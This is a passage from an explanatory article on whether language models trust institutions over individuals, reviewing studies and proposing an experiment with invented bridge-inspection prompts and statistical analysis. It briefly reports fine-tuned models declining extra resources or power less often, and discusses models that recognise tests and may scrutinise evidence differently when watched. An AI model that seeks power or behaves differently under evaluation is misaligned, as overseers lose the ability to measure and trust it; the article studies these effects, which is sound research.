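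The clinician is sometimes both the source of the claim and the person making the request. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) quotes a prompt that begins "I'm a senior clinician", whereas Science-Based Medicine quotes one in which "a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience" endorses the claim. The researchers reworded each introduction several times, so the 3-point increase may combine both versions.

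The question also changed, from whether the text contained anything incorrect in the neutral prompt to whether the statement was correct in the clinician prompt. A model that tends to answer yes would accept more false claims with the clinician prompt.

Other endorsements lowered acceptance. It fell to about one in eight when the prompt said that many people supported the claim. Acceptance with the clinician's endorsement was 3 points higher than with no endorsement and about 22 points higher than with popular support. If endorsements in general make models less likely to accept a claim, the larger difference may be the better estimate of how much the clinician's status adds.

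Neither figure can be compared with the much larger effect of a physician's endorsement in Mammen and colleagues' experiment, because the models in that experiment were answering exam questions and nobody had asked them to look for errors.

Small models did worst. Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64 percent of false claims, while GPT-4o accepted only 10.6 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current commercial models may accept fewer, but they could still be more likely to accept claims from some documents than from others.

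### Impossible statistics in a workplace thread

Pradhan and Goley looked more closely at style in their workplace threads by rewriting one source's message while keeping its number the same. They ran over a million trials on six models from four families. Besides the thread about customer retention, they wrote one about the return on an advertising campaign and one about how many people in a county had a disease. In each thread, an analyst reports a number alongside a senior colleague, an outside institution and another third party. The institution is an investment bank, an advertising platform or the state's disease surveillance system.

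The analyst's message either gave a bare number or added a description of data and methods. Some versions also included valid or impossible statistics, and others used jargon from a method that didn't suit the task. In one impossible version, the analyst estimates retention at 75 percent from 2,400 accounts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

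margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the margin is about 1.7 percentage points on either side. A margin of 0.03 points would require about 8 million accounts.

Given only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, the six models identified this flaw 95 to 100 percent of the time. They did less well in the other scenarios. All but GPT-5.4 usually noticed that a correlation in the disease estimate was too high, but no model caught the flaw in the advertising statistics more than 23 percent of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim, so some of their successes may reflect a tendency to object to everything.

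In the full thread, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the retention interval in only 12 to 29 percent of trials, and they typically endorsed the analyst anyway. Pradhan and Goley attribute this to the presence of several sources. But the instructions also changed, from reviewing a claim for errors to estimating a number, so a model asked for an estimate might overlook the interval even if it saw only the analyst's message.

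The models' estimates could have moved toward the analyst's figure just because it looked precise. To test this, the researchers asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for a number. Models chose the analyst 76 to 100 percent of the time when the message included methods and impossible statistics, and 7 to 36 percent of the time when it contained only a number.

### When an analyst outweighs an institution

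The researchers also measured how much the model's estimate changed when each source switched between a high and a low figure. The table shows the analyst's share of the total change, as a range across the six models. The second column, calculated from the figures in the threads, shows what the share would be if a model averaged the four numbers.

| Scenario | Simple average | Bare number | Methods and valid statistics | Methods and impossible statistics |
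|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 19% | 17–29% | 44–72% | 40–60% |
| Advertising return | 22% | 33–45% | 56–92% | 58–92% |
| Disease prevalence | 33% | 29–44% | 62–90% | 65–95% |

An analyst whose document included a description of methods and statistics usually had more influence than the other three sources combined, including the institution. Schuster and colleagues found that most models favour institutions over individuals, but their tables did not show how anyone had obtained the facts. Both results could hold for the same model if names matter mainly when a document has no other sign of quality.

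This experiment doesn't compare the kinds of source fairly either. A colleague passes on the bank's figure in one sentence, without explaining how the bank calculated it. If the bank had described its data and the analyst hadn't, the model might have favored the bank's figure.

Pradhan and Goley also varied the senior colleague's status, for instance by mentioning a meeting with the other partners. On their scale from 0 to 1, this changed reliance on the analyst by 0.000 on average. Adding methods and valid statistics to a bare claim changed it by 0.445 when only the analyst gave a view. The average for status seems to include threads where the senior colleague agreed with the analyst and threads where they disagreed, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The senior colleague is also the person asking the model for its estimate, and offers only a personal impression.

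In a separate comparison, disclosing a conflict of interest raised reliance on the analyst by only 0.018. But some of the disclosures don't reveal a conflict. According to one, the analyst's model predicted a surge in disease two weeks before the state noticed it, which is a reason to trust the analyst.

### Probes for methods and numbers

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the internal activity of Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B to find out what information the models encoded about the analyst's message. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising the vocabulary of one subject alone. Their score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen message of one type above a randomly chosen message of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

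Probes that separated suitable methods from misplaced jargon scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes that separated valid from impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read the message by itself, the scores for statistics rose to 0.87 and 0.88. The researchers conclude that the models detect invalid numbers but lose that signal when combining several sources.

The second half of that conclusion is less certain than it seems, because the averages treat a probe that is always wrong the same as one that is always right. A probe trained on the disease claims and tested on the retention claims actually scored 0.00, meaning it ranked every pair the wrong way round. A general signal for impossible numbers should point the same way in both scenarios, so the probes may have responded to something more superficial, such as particular digits or the number of decimal places.

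The evidence that models respond to how an analysis is described is stronger, since both the models' behaviour and the probes support it. Unsuitable jargon had little influence on the estimates, so technical vocabulary alone isn't enough to sway them. Official reports often describe data and methods, while individuals' remarks seldom do. A model that relies on such descriptions would therefore favour institutions in realistic documents even if it ignored their names. Mammen and colleagues' steering experiment also supports this.

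### News outlets in generated answers

Search assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity cite web pages in their answers, so researchers can count which sources they use. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, isolated the model's part in choosing citations. They gave five models a question and two articles about the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and asked for an answer with citations. They did this for 1,340 events from 2024, with the articles in both orders. Their measure of political preference was:

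(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100

All five models favoured the left-leaning outlets, with scores from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-14B. A score of 10.6 means about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article.

When the researchers removed or swapped the outlets' names, the preference followed the name rather than the content. The models could identify an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but struggled to do so from the text of an article. Asking the models to be neutral made the preference stronger, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' test on articles from AllSides. Every outlet was an organisation, so neither study tested whether a model would rather cite an organisation or a person.

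### Citation counts in deployed assistants

Audits of deployed assistants don't control which pages the model sees. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants cited a few websites repeatedly and many others rarely. A detection tool classified about 16 percent of the cited pages as AI-generated. Such a page may have no human author who is accountable for its claims, even if an organisation published it.

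*Readability and Citation Sources of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Lymphoma-Related Health Questions* found that ChatGPT's references came mostly from government and institutional sources. This could mean that the model gives more weight to such sources, that agencies and hospitals publish most of the material about lymphoma, or that the search engine ranks their pages higher.

Take an invented example in which agencies and individuals have each published 100 pages about the wells in Halvern:

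| Stage | Agencies' pages | Individuals' pages |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 100 | 100 |
| Open to the assistant | 90 | 60 |
| Returned by the search engine | 27 | 6 |
| Cited in the answer | 9 | 3 |

The model cited half of the individuals' pages it received but only a third of the agencies' pages, so its own choices favoured individuals. Agencies still got 75 percent of the citations because the model received more of their pages. Citation counts alone would therefore wrongly suggest that it preferred agencies.

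Availability can also work against institutions. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites with misinformation do. Crawlers are the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. An assistant could therefore cite few newspapers because it can't access them. Companies also try to influence what assistants find, for example by publishing AI-generated lists of the best products that rank their own first.

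Models may cite other sources even when given a fixed list. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), researchers selected ten news outlets for the models to use, but classified 24.9 percent of ChatGPT's citations, 62.5 percent of Claude's and 99.4 percent of Gemini's as coming from elsewhere. Most citations to the ten outlets went to the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN.

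An assistant can also cite a page without accepting its claims. In a memo on the sources language models cite, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) notes that the models' answers are often more balanced than the pages they link to. An assistant might cite a government's website to describe the government's position accurately, then explain why others dispute it. Counting citations would not distinguish this answer from one that repeated the government's claim as fact.

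Sorting citations by website can also hide who made a claim. Allaham and Diakopoulos use "source" to mean a web address, but one site can carry claims by many people. A newspaper's site includes opinion columns by named writers, and Reddit hosts posts by pseudonymous users, some of whom copy official statements. If the Halvern Bridge Authority posted Marta Ilves's signed inspection report, an audit that sorts by website would count a citation to it as institutional, even if the assistant relied on the report because she signed it.

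## A measurement that would answer the question

A model might be more likely to accept a claim from a civil registry than from Matthew Chen because the registry is an organisation, because it knows the subject or because it is accountable. An experimenter could separate these reasons by having institutions and people make the same claims, and independently varying whether each source knows the subject and whether it would face consequences for being wrong. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, so the examples use invented acceptance rates.

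Official guidance on testing models covers only part of what this would involve. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark tests, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). An experiment on sources would measure how models tend to respond, but *Best Practice* mainly covers what models can do and leaves out tests of such tendencies. Much of its advice still applies, such as running each item several times and checking automatic graders against human judgments.

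### Confounds and controls

In most earlier studies, something else changed along with the kind of source. The table lists each of these confounds with a way to control for it.

| Confound | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A civil registry keeps birth records, but nothing connects Matthew Chen with them. | Give both kinds of source the same expertise, related to the claim in half the prompts and unrelated in the other half. |
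| Stated reliability | A bare name leaves the model to guess how often the source is right. | Leave track records out of one run and give every source the same record in another. |
| Fame | Leading economists' names raised three models' ratings of papers much more than unknown names did. | Invent every name and search for accidental matches with real ones. |
| Topic fit | The models that Khan and colleagues tested strongly preferred a medical journal's name on medical papers but not on computer vision papers. | Use names that don't mention a subject, and describe the source's field in a separate sentence. |
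| Number of people implied | An agency's name suggests a staff who check each other's work. | Say in every prompt that one person did the work and nobody reviewed it. |
| Style | In workplace threads, a description of methods gave an analyst much more influence. | Use the same template, verb and level of detail for every source. |
| Order | Assertions had more influence when they were next to the question. | Put the claim before the other evidence in half the prompts and after it in the rest, and rotate the answer options. |
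| Repetition | A second copy of one user's table outweighed an agency in nearly all the models that Schuster and colleagues tested. | State each claim once and name every source equally often. |
| Privacy rules | ChatGPT once ended any chat that mentioned certain real people. | Have invented adults make claims about objects, and count refusals separately. |

Some of these controls make the institution unusual, since real agencies typically have staff and review procedures, not a lone inspector whose work nobody checks. That lone-inspector control is still needed to measure whether it matters that the source is an organisation. Even if the experiment found no difference, a chatbot could favour an agency's press release over an individual's email because of the release's style or the checks it describes.

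The experimenter also needs many names, because with only one invented institute, the result could depend on how that name sounds. Assigning fifty institutions and fifty people to claims at random would make this much less likely. The institutions should include offices, companies and societies as well as institutes, since a word such as "institute" may itself suggest expertise.

### True and false claims

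The claims should be about invented objects, but a model can't tell true claims about an invented bridge from false ones unless the prompt contains evidence besides the source's word.

For example, the claim might be that the Halvern footbridge has a cracked cable. The experimenter decides at random whether the cable is cracked, then gives the model a tension reading from it. In the prompt, the experimenter explains that readings average 100 for sound cables and 80 for cracked ones, with a standard deviation of 10 for each. A reading of 75 suggests a crack and a reading of 105 suggests a sound cable, but a reading of 91 could easily come from either. Someone who ignored the source of the claim and classified a cable as cracked whenever its reading was below 90 would be right about 84 percent of the time.

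Half the claims should be true and half false. Half should also report a problem and half report no problem. Otherwise, a model that tended to answer yes to any question would appear to trust every source. The claims should cover perhaps 20 subjects, such as water quality and train delays, because claims about one subject would only show how the model treats claims about that subject.

Every claim then appears in nine versions, each in a separate conversation. Eight attribute the claim to a source, one for each combination of source type (institution or individual), accountability (present or absent) and expertise (relevant or irrelevant). The ninth is the unattributed baseline, which states the claim as a plain sentence, without the "No source available" label that Schuster and colleagues used.

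Each version also needs several wordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six paraphrases of most questions to measure how further training changes a model's behaviour. Six wordings of each claim would show whether a difference between sources depends on a particular phrase.

A pilot could identify subjects on which models accept an intermediate share of unattributed claims, so that a difference has room to appear. The pilot should use different claims from the main experiment. The International Network recommends this separation whenever evaluators adjust a test before running it, and calls mixing the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If the experimenter instead kept the pilot claims that scored near 50 percent and reused those scores as the baseline, some would move away from 50 percent on a second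 run by chance alone.

### Prompts for the four main conditions

The following prompts combine the kind of source with accountability. In all four, the source has relevant expertise.

| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| Accountable institution | The Corvane Institute of Halvern reports that the town's footbridge has a cracked cable. The institute has inspected bridge cables for 12 years. One inspector examined the bridge alone, and nobody reviewed the work. The town council can question the institute about the report. If the report is wrong, the institute will lose a month's income. |
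| Unaccountable institution | The Corvane Institute of Halvern reports that the town's footbridge has a cracked cable. The institute has inspected bridge cables for 12 years. One inspector examined the bridge alone, and nobody reviewed the work. The town council cannot question the institute about the report. If the report is wrong, the institute will lose nothing. |
| Accountable person | Marta Ilves of Halvern reports that the town's footbridge has a cracked cable. Ilves has inspected bridge cables for 12 years. She examined the bridge alone, and nobody reviewed the work. The town council can question Ilves about the report. If the report is wrong, Ilves will lose a month's income. |
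| Unaccountable person | Marta Ilves of Halvern reports that the town's footbridge has a cracked cable. Ilves has inspected bridge cables for 12 years. She examined the bridge alone, and nobody reviewed the work. The town council cannot question Ilves about the report. If the report is wrong, Ilves will lose nothing. |

After each text, the model gets the tension reading and the question "Does the footbridge have a cracked cable?" with the options yes, no and can't tell. It counts as accepting the claim if it chooses the option that agrees with the source. To make the expertise irrelevant, the experimenter replaces "bridge cables" in the second sentence with something like "museum collections". In separate conversations, the model answers in its own words so that raters can code hedging and refusals.

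The penalty applies to any wrong report, including one that misses a crack, so it doesn't encourage errors in one direction. A month's income is also a more comparable loss for an institute and a person than a fixed sum. Ilves has no employer in these prompts, so no organisation backs her claim.

The prompts for unaccountable sources include an explicit statement that the source has nothing to lose. Without it, the model might respond as if institutes usually face penalties and individuals usually don't, and the comparison would again mix the kind of source with its accountability. But this statement may act as a warning. A third version, tested on some of the claims, could replace the last two sentences with neutral ones about the weather on the day of the inspection. If acceptance were the same with the neutral sentences as with the penalty, and lower only with the statement that the source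 had nothing to lose, the model would be responding to the warning.

The experimenter should also check, in separate conversations, that the model can identify who made the claim and what happens if it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues did a similar check that models understood who would read their answers.

### The statistical model

The analysis can use *logistic regression*, a standard method for outcomes with two values. Here the outcome is whether the model accepts the claim:

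logit P(accept) = claim + b1 kind + b2 accountability + b3 expertise + b4 (kind × accountability)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). The first term gives each claim its own starting level, because some claims are easier to believe than others. Kind is 1 for an institution and 0 for a person. Accountability is 1 if the source faces questions and a penalty, and expertise is 1 if the source has relevant expertise. Multiplying kind by accountability gives 1 only for accountable institutions, so b4 measures how much the effect of accountability differs between institutions and people.

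| Question | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Does the model favour institutions over persons when neither is accountable? | b1 |
| Does it favour institutions when both are accountable? | b1 + b4 |
| Does accountability help a person's claim? | b2 |
| Does accountability help an institution's claim? | b2 + b4 |
| Does it favour an unaccountable institution over an accountable person? | b1 − b2 |
| Does relevant expertise help? | b3 |

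In each case, a positive value means yes. Raising e to that value gives an *odds ratio*, the factor by which the odds of acceptance change.

Suppose a study compares a registry that keeps the relevant records with a person who has no connection to them. The model accepts 52 percent of the registry's claims and 40 percent of the person's, an odds ratio of about 1.6. A second study compares an institution and a person with the same relevant expertise, and the model accepts 50 and 47 percent of their claims, an odds ratio of about 1.1. The gap in log-odds is about three-quarters smaller in the second study, but someone who had only the first would have attributed the whole original gap to the kind of source.

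Now add accountability to the second study:

| | Unaccountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 47% | 55% |
| Institution | 50% | 52% |

From these percentages, b1 is 0.12, b2 is 0.32 and b4 is −0.24. The institution has a slight advantage when neither source has anything to lose, but the person has the advantage when both do, because b1 + b4 is −0.12. A study that compared only the accountable institution with the unaccountable person would have found a 5-point preference for institutions and missed that accountable people did best.

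These coefficients ignore differences between claims. Including the claim term would usually move them somewhat further from zero, because averaging over easy and difficult claims pulls an odds ratio toward 1. The unattributed baseline has no kind, accountability or expertise, so it doesn't fit into the equation. The experimenter can instead subtract its acceptance rate from the rate for each of the other eight versions to see whether a source raises or lowers acceptance.

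Treating the claims as a random sample from a larger population turns the regression into a *generalised linear mixed model*. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, shows how to use such models to analyse AI benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication, these models are well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. The announcement also distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. An experiment on sources should estimate performance on the wider population, because its purpose is to learn how a model treats such claims in general, not just the one about the Halvern footbridge. The estimates are then less certain, since another sample of claims might have given a different answer.

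The method has a precedent in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how answers change with search and other conditions. The study gives each prompt its own starting level, reports effects as odds ratios with 95 percent intervals, and tests whether two conditions modify each other's effects, as b4 does here.

Testing many quantities produces false positives. Six questions about each of ten models make 60 tests, and at the usual 5 percent level about three would look significant even if sources had no effect. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* adjusts its main tests to limit the expected share of false discoveries and treats the rest as exploratory. Schuster and colleagues used a stricter adjustment, the Holm-Bonferroni method, which limits the chance of even one false positive. An experimenter should choose the main tests before collecting data. One obvious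 candidate is b1 + b4, which compares an institution with a person when both are accountable.

### Separating credulity from discrimination

Overall acceptance rates mix a model's sensitivity, or discrimination, with its general readiness to trust. A standard measure of sensitivity alone is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50 percent, 1.28 for 90 percent and −0.52 for 30 percent. A model that accepted true and false claims equally often would have a d′ of 0.

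Suppose a model responds to the two kinds of source as follows:

| Source | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |
| Person | 85% | 30% | 1.56 |

The model accepts more claims from institutions but distinguishes true claims from false ones better when they come from persons. Perhaps it gives less weight to the tension reading when an institution has already given the answer. If it had accepted 94 percent of the institutions' true claims and 49 percent of their false ones, d′ would have been 1.58, nearly the same as for persons. The institution's name would then have made the model more likely to accept claims without changing how well it distinguished true from false.

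A model that used only the reading, and used it perfectly, would reach a d′ of 2, because the averages for sound and cracked cables are two standard deviations apart. This is the upper limit, since the source is right exactly half the time in the experiment and so adds no information. The model can't detect how often the source is right, because each conversation contains only one claim.

A lower d′ doesn't always mean worse answers in ordinary use. In the experiment, the model in the table judges 70 percent of the institutions' claims correctly and 77.5 percent of the persons'. But if 90 percent of the claims institutions publish were true, the model would judge 86 percent of them correctly at the acceptance rates in the table. If it treated institutions as cautiously as persons, it would judge only 83.5 percent correctly, because it would reject more true claims. Extra trust in institutions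 can therefore be sensible if they are right more often.

The regression can estimate d′ directly if the experimenter replaces the logit with z and adds two terms, one for whether the claim is true and one for the product of truth and kind. The coefficient of the first term is d′ for persons, and the coefficient of the second is how much d′ changes for institutions.

### Giving every source the same record

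If the model favours institutions in this first run, the cause could be warranted updating or authority bias. To help separate the two, a second run can use the same four prompts with this sentence added to each: "Of this source's 100 earlier reports on bridge cables, 80 were correct, and the same rules applied to all of them."

The last part of the sentence means that the record already reflects any extra care that a penalty produces. A careful reader should then trust all four sources almost equally, so b1, b2 and b4 should all be close to zero.

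Shapira and colleagues note that ordinary conversation seldom contains enough information to calculate how far a model should change its mind. These prompts can. Suppose the prompt also says that half of all such bridges have a cracked cable, and that sources miss cracks as often as they report false ones. A report of a crack from a source that is right 80 percent of the time multiplies the odds of a crack by 4. A reading of 95 is about 2.7 times as likely from a sound cable as from a cracked one, so it divides the odds by 2.7. The final odds are about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. An experimenter could ask the model for a probability and compare it with this figure.

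If the model gave 75 percent for the institute and 60 percent for Ilves, its figure for the institute would be too high. If it gave 60 and 45 percent, its figure for Ilves would be too low. The difference is 15 points in both cases, so comparing the two figures alone couldn't show which one was wrong.

### How many claims the experiment needs

The experimenter attributes each claim once to an institution and once to a person, then compares the model's two answers. Suppose the answers differ for 20 percent of the claims. For 11.5 percent, the model accepts only the institution's version, and for 8.5 percent, only the person's. The model's acceptance rate is then 3 percentage points higher for institutions.

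Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. With a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, it becomes:

number of claims = 7.85 × variance of the paired difference / (difference)²

The variance is approximately the share of pairs that disagree, 0.20, and the difference is 0.03, or 3 points. The experiment therefore needs about 1,740 claims. To detect a difference of 1.5 points, it would need about 7,000. With 24 claims, it could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 26 points.

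Attributing each claim to both an institution and an individual keeps the required number of claims manageable. If institutions and individuals made different claims, and the model accepted about half of them, each group would need about 4,360 claims.

The full design can detect an average difference with even fewer claims, because each claim provides four comparisons between an institution and a person, one for each combination of accountability and expertise. If chance disagreements in the four comparisons are independent, about 440 claims are enough to detect an average difference of 3 points. Testing whether accountability changes the gap between institutions and persons takes more claims, because it involves subtracting one difference from another. Detecting a 3-point change in this gap again requires about 1,740 claims.

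Six wordings of one claim provide less evidence than six separate claims, because a model that finds one claim about the bridge implausible will probably reject most paraphrases of it too. Statisticians call such a group of related answers a *cluster*. Miller found that accounting for clusters made the margin of error about three times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage. For the same reason, the peer review experiment by Howell and colleagues gives precise results for its ten manuscripts but much less certain ones for manuscripts in general.

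Software for this already exists. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and clustered comparisons for model evaluations, using methods that are decades old. The UK's AI Security Institute offers HiBayES, a framework for modelling data with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects. The institute warns that conventional methods ignore this structure and can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do.

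### When there seems to be no difference

A small experiment could miss a large effect, so a non-significant difference doesn't show that a model treats two sources alike. *Equivalence testing* addresses this problem. The experimenter decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, such as anything under 3 points in either direction, and concludes that the sources are equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference falls inside that range. The interval is 90 rather than 95 percent because the procedure runs a separate test at the 5 percent level for each end of the range.

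With 1,740 claims and 20 percent disagreement, the 90 percent interval extends about 1.8 points on either side of the result:

| Difference found | 90 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −1.3 to 2.3 | Equivalent |
| 2.0 points | 0.2 to 3.8 | Undecided |
| 4.0 points | 2.2 to 5.8 | The model favours institutions |

The 2-point result isn't significant at the 5 percent level, because its 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. But the interval also includes differences of more than 3 points, so it would be wrong to report the result as "no effect".

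Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. If the true difference were zero, the experiment would need about 1,900 claims for an 80 percent chance of a conclusive result.

The choice of 3 points is a judgment, and an experimenter who made it after seeing the data could always pick a range wide enough to contain the interval. Registering the plan before the experiment prevents this, and the International Network describes preregistration as best practice. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the interval, so readers can apply their own standard.

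A null test also makes a null result more believable. The experimenter runs one condition twice and compares the results, which should differ only by chance. Kaplan did this with 40 versions of the models, and the two samples differed by 0.6 points on average. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

The other check is a positive control, a change that should have an effect. Kaplan trained models on harmful medical advice and confirmed that the test detected a change in their behaviour. An experiment on sources could compare a source that was right 95 times out of 100 with one that was right 50 times. If the model accepted claims from both equally often, the experiment couldn't show much about accountability, because even explicit evidence of reliability would have made no difference.

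### Models that don't reveal probabilities

Many commercial models return only their answers, so the experimenter has to ask the same question several times and count how often the model accepts the claim. Repeating the question reduces the variance. Suppose half of the 0.20 variance comes from the model answering differently each time and half from real differences between claims. Five answers per prompt reduce the first part from 0.10 to 0.02, which lowers the total to 0.12. The experiment then needs about 1,050 claims instead of 1,740.

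Repeated sampling also needs more answers overall. To compare two sources, 1,740 claims with one answer per prompt require 3,480 answers, while 1,050 claims with five answers per prompt require 10,500. Repeated sampling makes sense when good claims are hard to write and answers are easy to generate. It can't remove the differences between claims, so further answers soon help little. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five-ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds.

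Miller advises against setting the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. At zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, so it always accepts a claim that would otherwise have a 52 percent chance of acceptance. If an institution's name raised the chance of acceptance from 52 to 70 percent, the experiment would find no change, but a rise from 48 to 52 percent would flip the answer every time. The International Network adds that answers can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

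For written answers, a language model can do most of the grading if people check a sample. When Kaplan had a model score 600 replies twice, the two labels matched 98.5 percent of the time. The grader accounted for 2 to 16 percent of the variability in that study's comparisons, so adding questions would have improved precision more than improving the grader. But a consistent grader can still be biased, so it shouldn't be shown the source.

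The experimenter should also test models with and without reasoning where possible, because reasoning can change the results substantially. Kaplan trained several models on harmful advice. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, one model's rate of properly declining extra resources or power fell by 30 points with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it fell by only 1.2 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A preference for institutions might similarly appear in quick answers and disappear when the model works through the evidence first. Reasoning could also create a difference that quick answers don't show, if a model has to think about a penalty before it realises that the penalty makes a source more careful.

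### Models that recognise a test

An invented town, a tension reading and a sentence about penalties look like parts of an experiment. A model that detects this may examine the evidence more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. If it did so equally in every condition, the comparison between sources might still be valid, although the effects could be smaller than in real use. It would be a bigger problem if some conditions looked more artificial than others. News stories often name accountable institutions but rarely mention that an inspector faces no penalty, so a model might apply the extra scrutiny only when the source is unaccountable.

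To check for this, the experimenter can have other models rate how much each prompt looks like a test. Kaplan used a scale from 1 to 7 and found that the questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much change as the others. In an experiment on sources, the ratings should be similar across the nine versions, and the difference between institutions and individuals should not depend on the ratings.

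It is also useful to check the models' reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the International Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Realistic tasks provide better evidence, and Khan and colleagues also recommend testing models in conditions close to actual use. A user could paste in several messages, including the report on the bridge, and ask for a short notice to residents. The experimenter would record whether the notice says that the bridge has a cracked cable.

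The realistic version would have fewer controls, so it couldn't replace the main experiment. But if institutions had an advantage in the notices and not in the controlled prompts, the experimenter could add features such as official wording or a review procedure back to the prompts one at a time to find out which matter.

### Possible results

In the table, "no difference" means the experiment has shown equivalence, not just that it failed to find a significant effect. The first run leaves out track records, and the second gives every source the same long record, earned under the same rules.

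| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Relevant expertise raises acceptance, but the kind of source makes no difference. | Models don't favour institutions as such. Their apparent preference in earlier studies could come from expertise or other things that the names implied. |
| Institutions have an advantage in the first run but not in the second. | Models assume that institutions are more accurate and drop the assumption when they have better evidence. |
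| Institutions have the same advantage in both runs. | Models give the institution's name more weight than its reliability supports. This is authority bias. |
| Accountability raises acceptance in the first run by similar amounts for institutions and persons, but not in the second. | Models treat accountability as a sign of reliability, whoever the source is. |
| Accountability still raises acceptance in the second run. | Models give too much weight to penalties whose effect the record already reflects. |
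| Accountability raises acceptance only for persons. | Models may already assume that institutions answer for their claims, or may not understand what a penalty means for an institution. |
| Accountability makes no difference in the first run, although models understood the penalty and responded to stated reliability in the positive control. | Models don't infer that a source with something to lose is likely to be more careful. |
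| Institutions' true and false claims both gain acceptance, and d′ stays the same. | The institution's name makes models more trusting without changing how well they judge claims. |
| Acceptance is equal, but models hedge more about persons' claims. | The kind of source affects how models present a claim, and users may come away with different impressions. |
| Models refuse more often when a person is the source, and just as often when the same person only took the photographs. | A policy about named people is a more likely cause than distrust of the source. |
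| The interval includes zero but extends beyond 3 points. | The experiment is too small to settle the question. |
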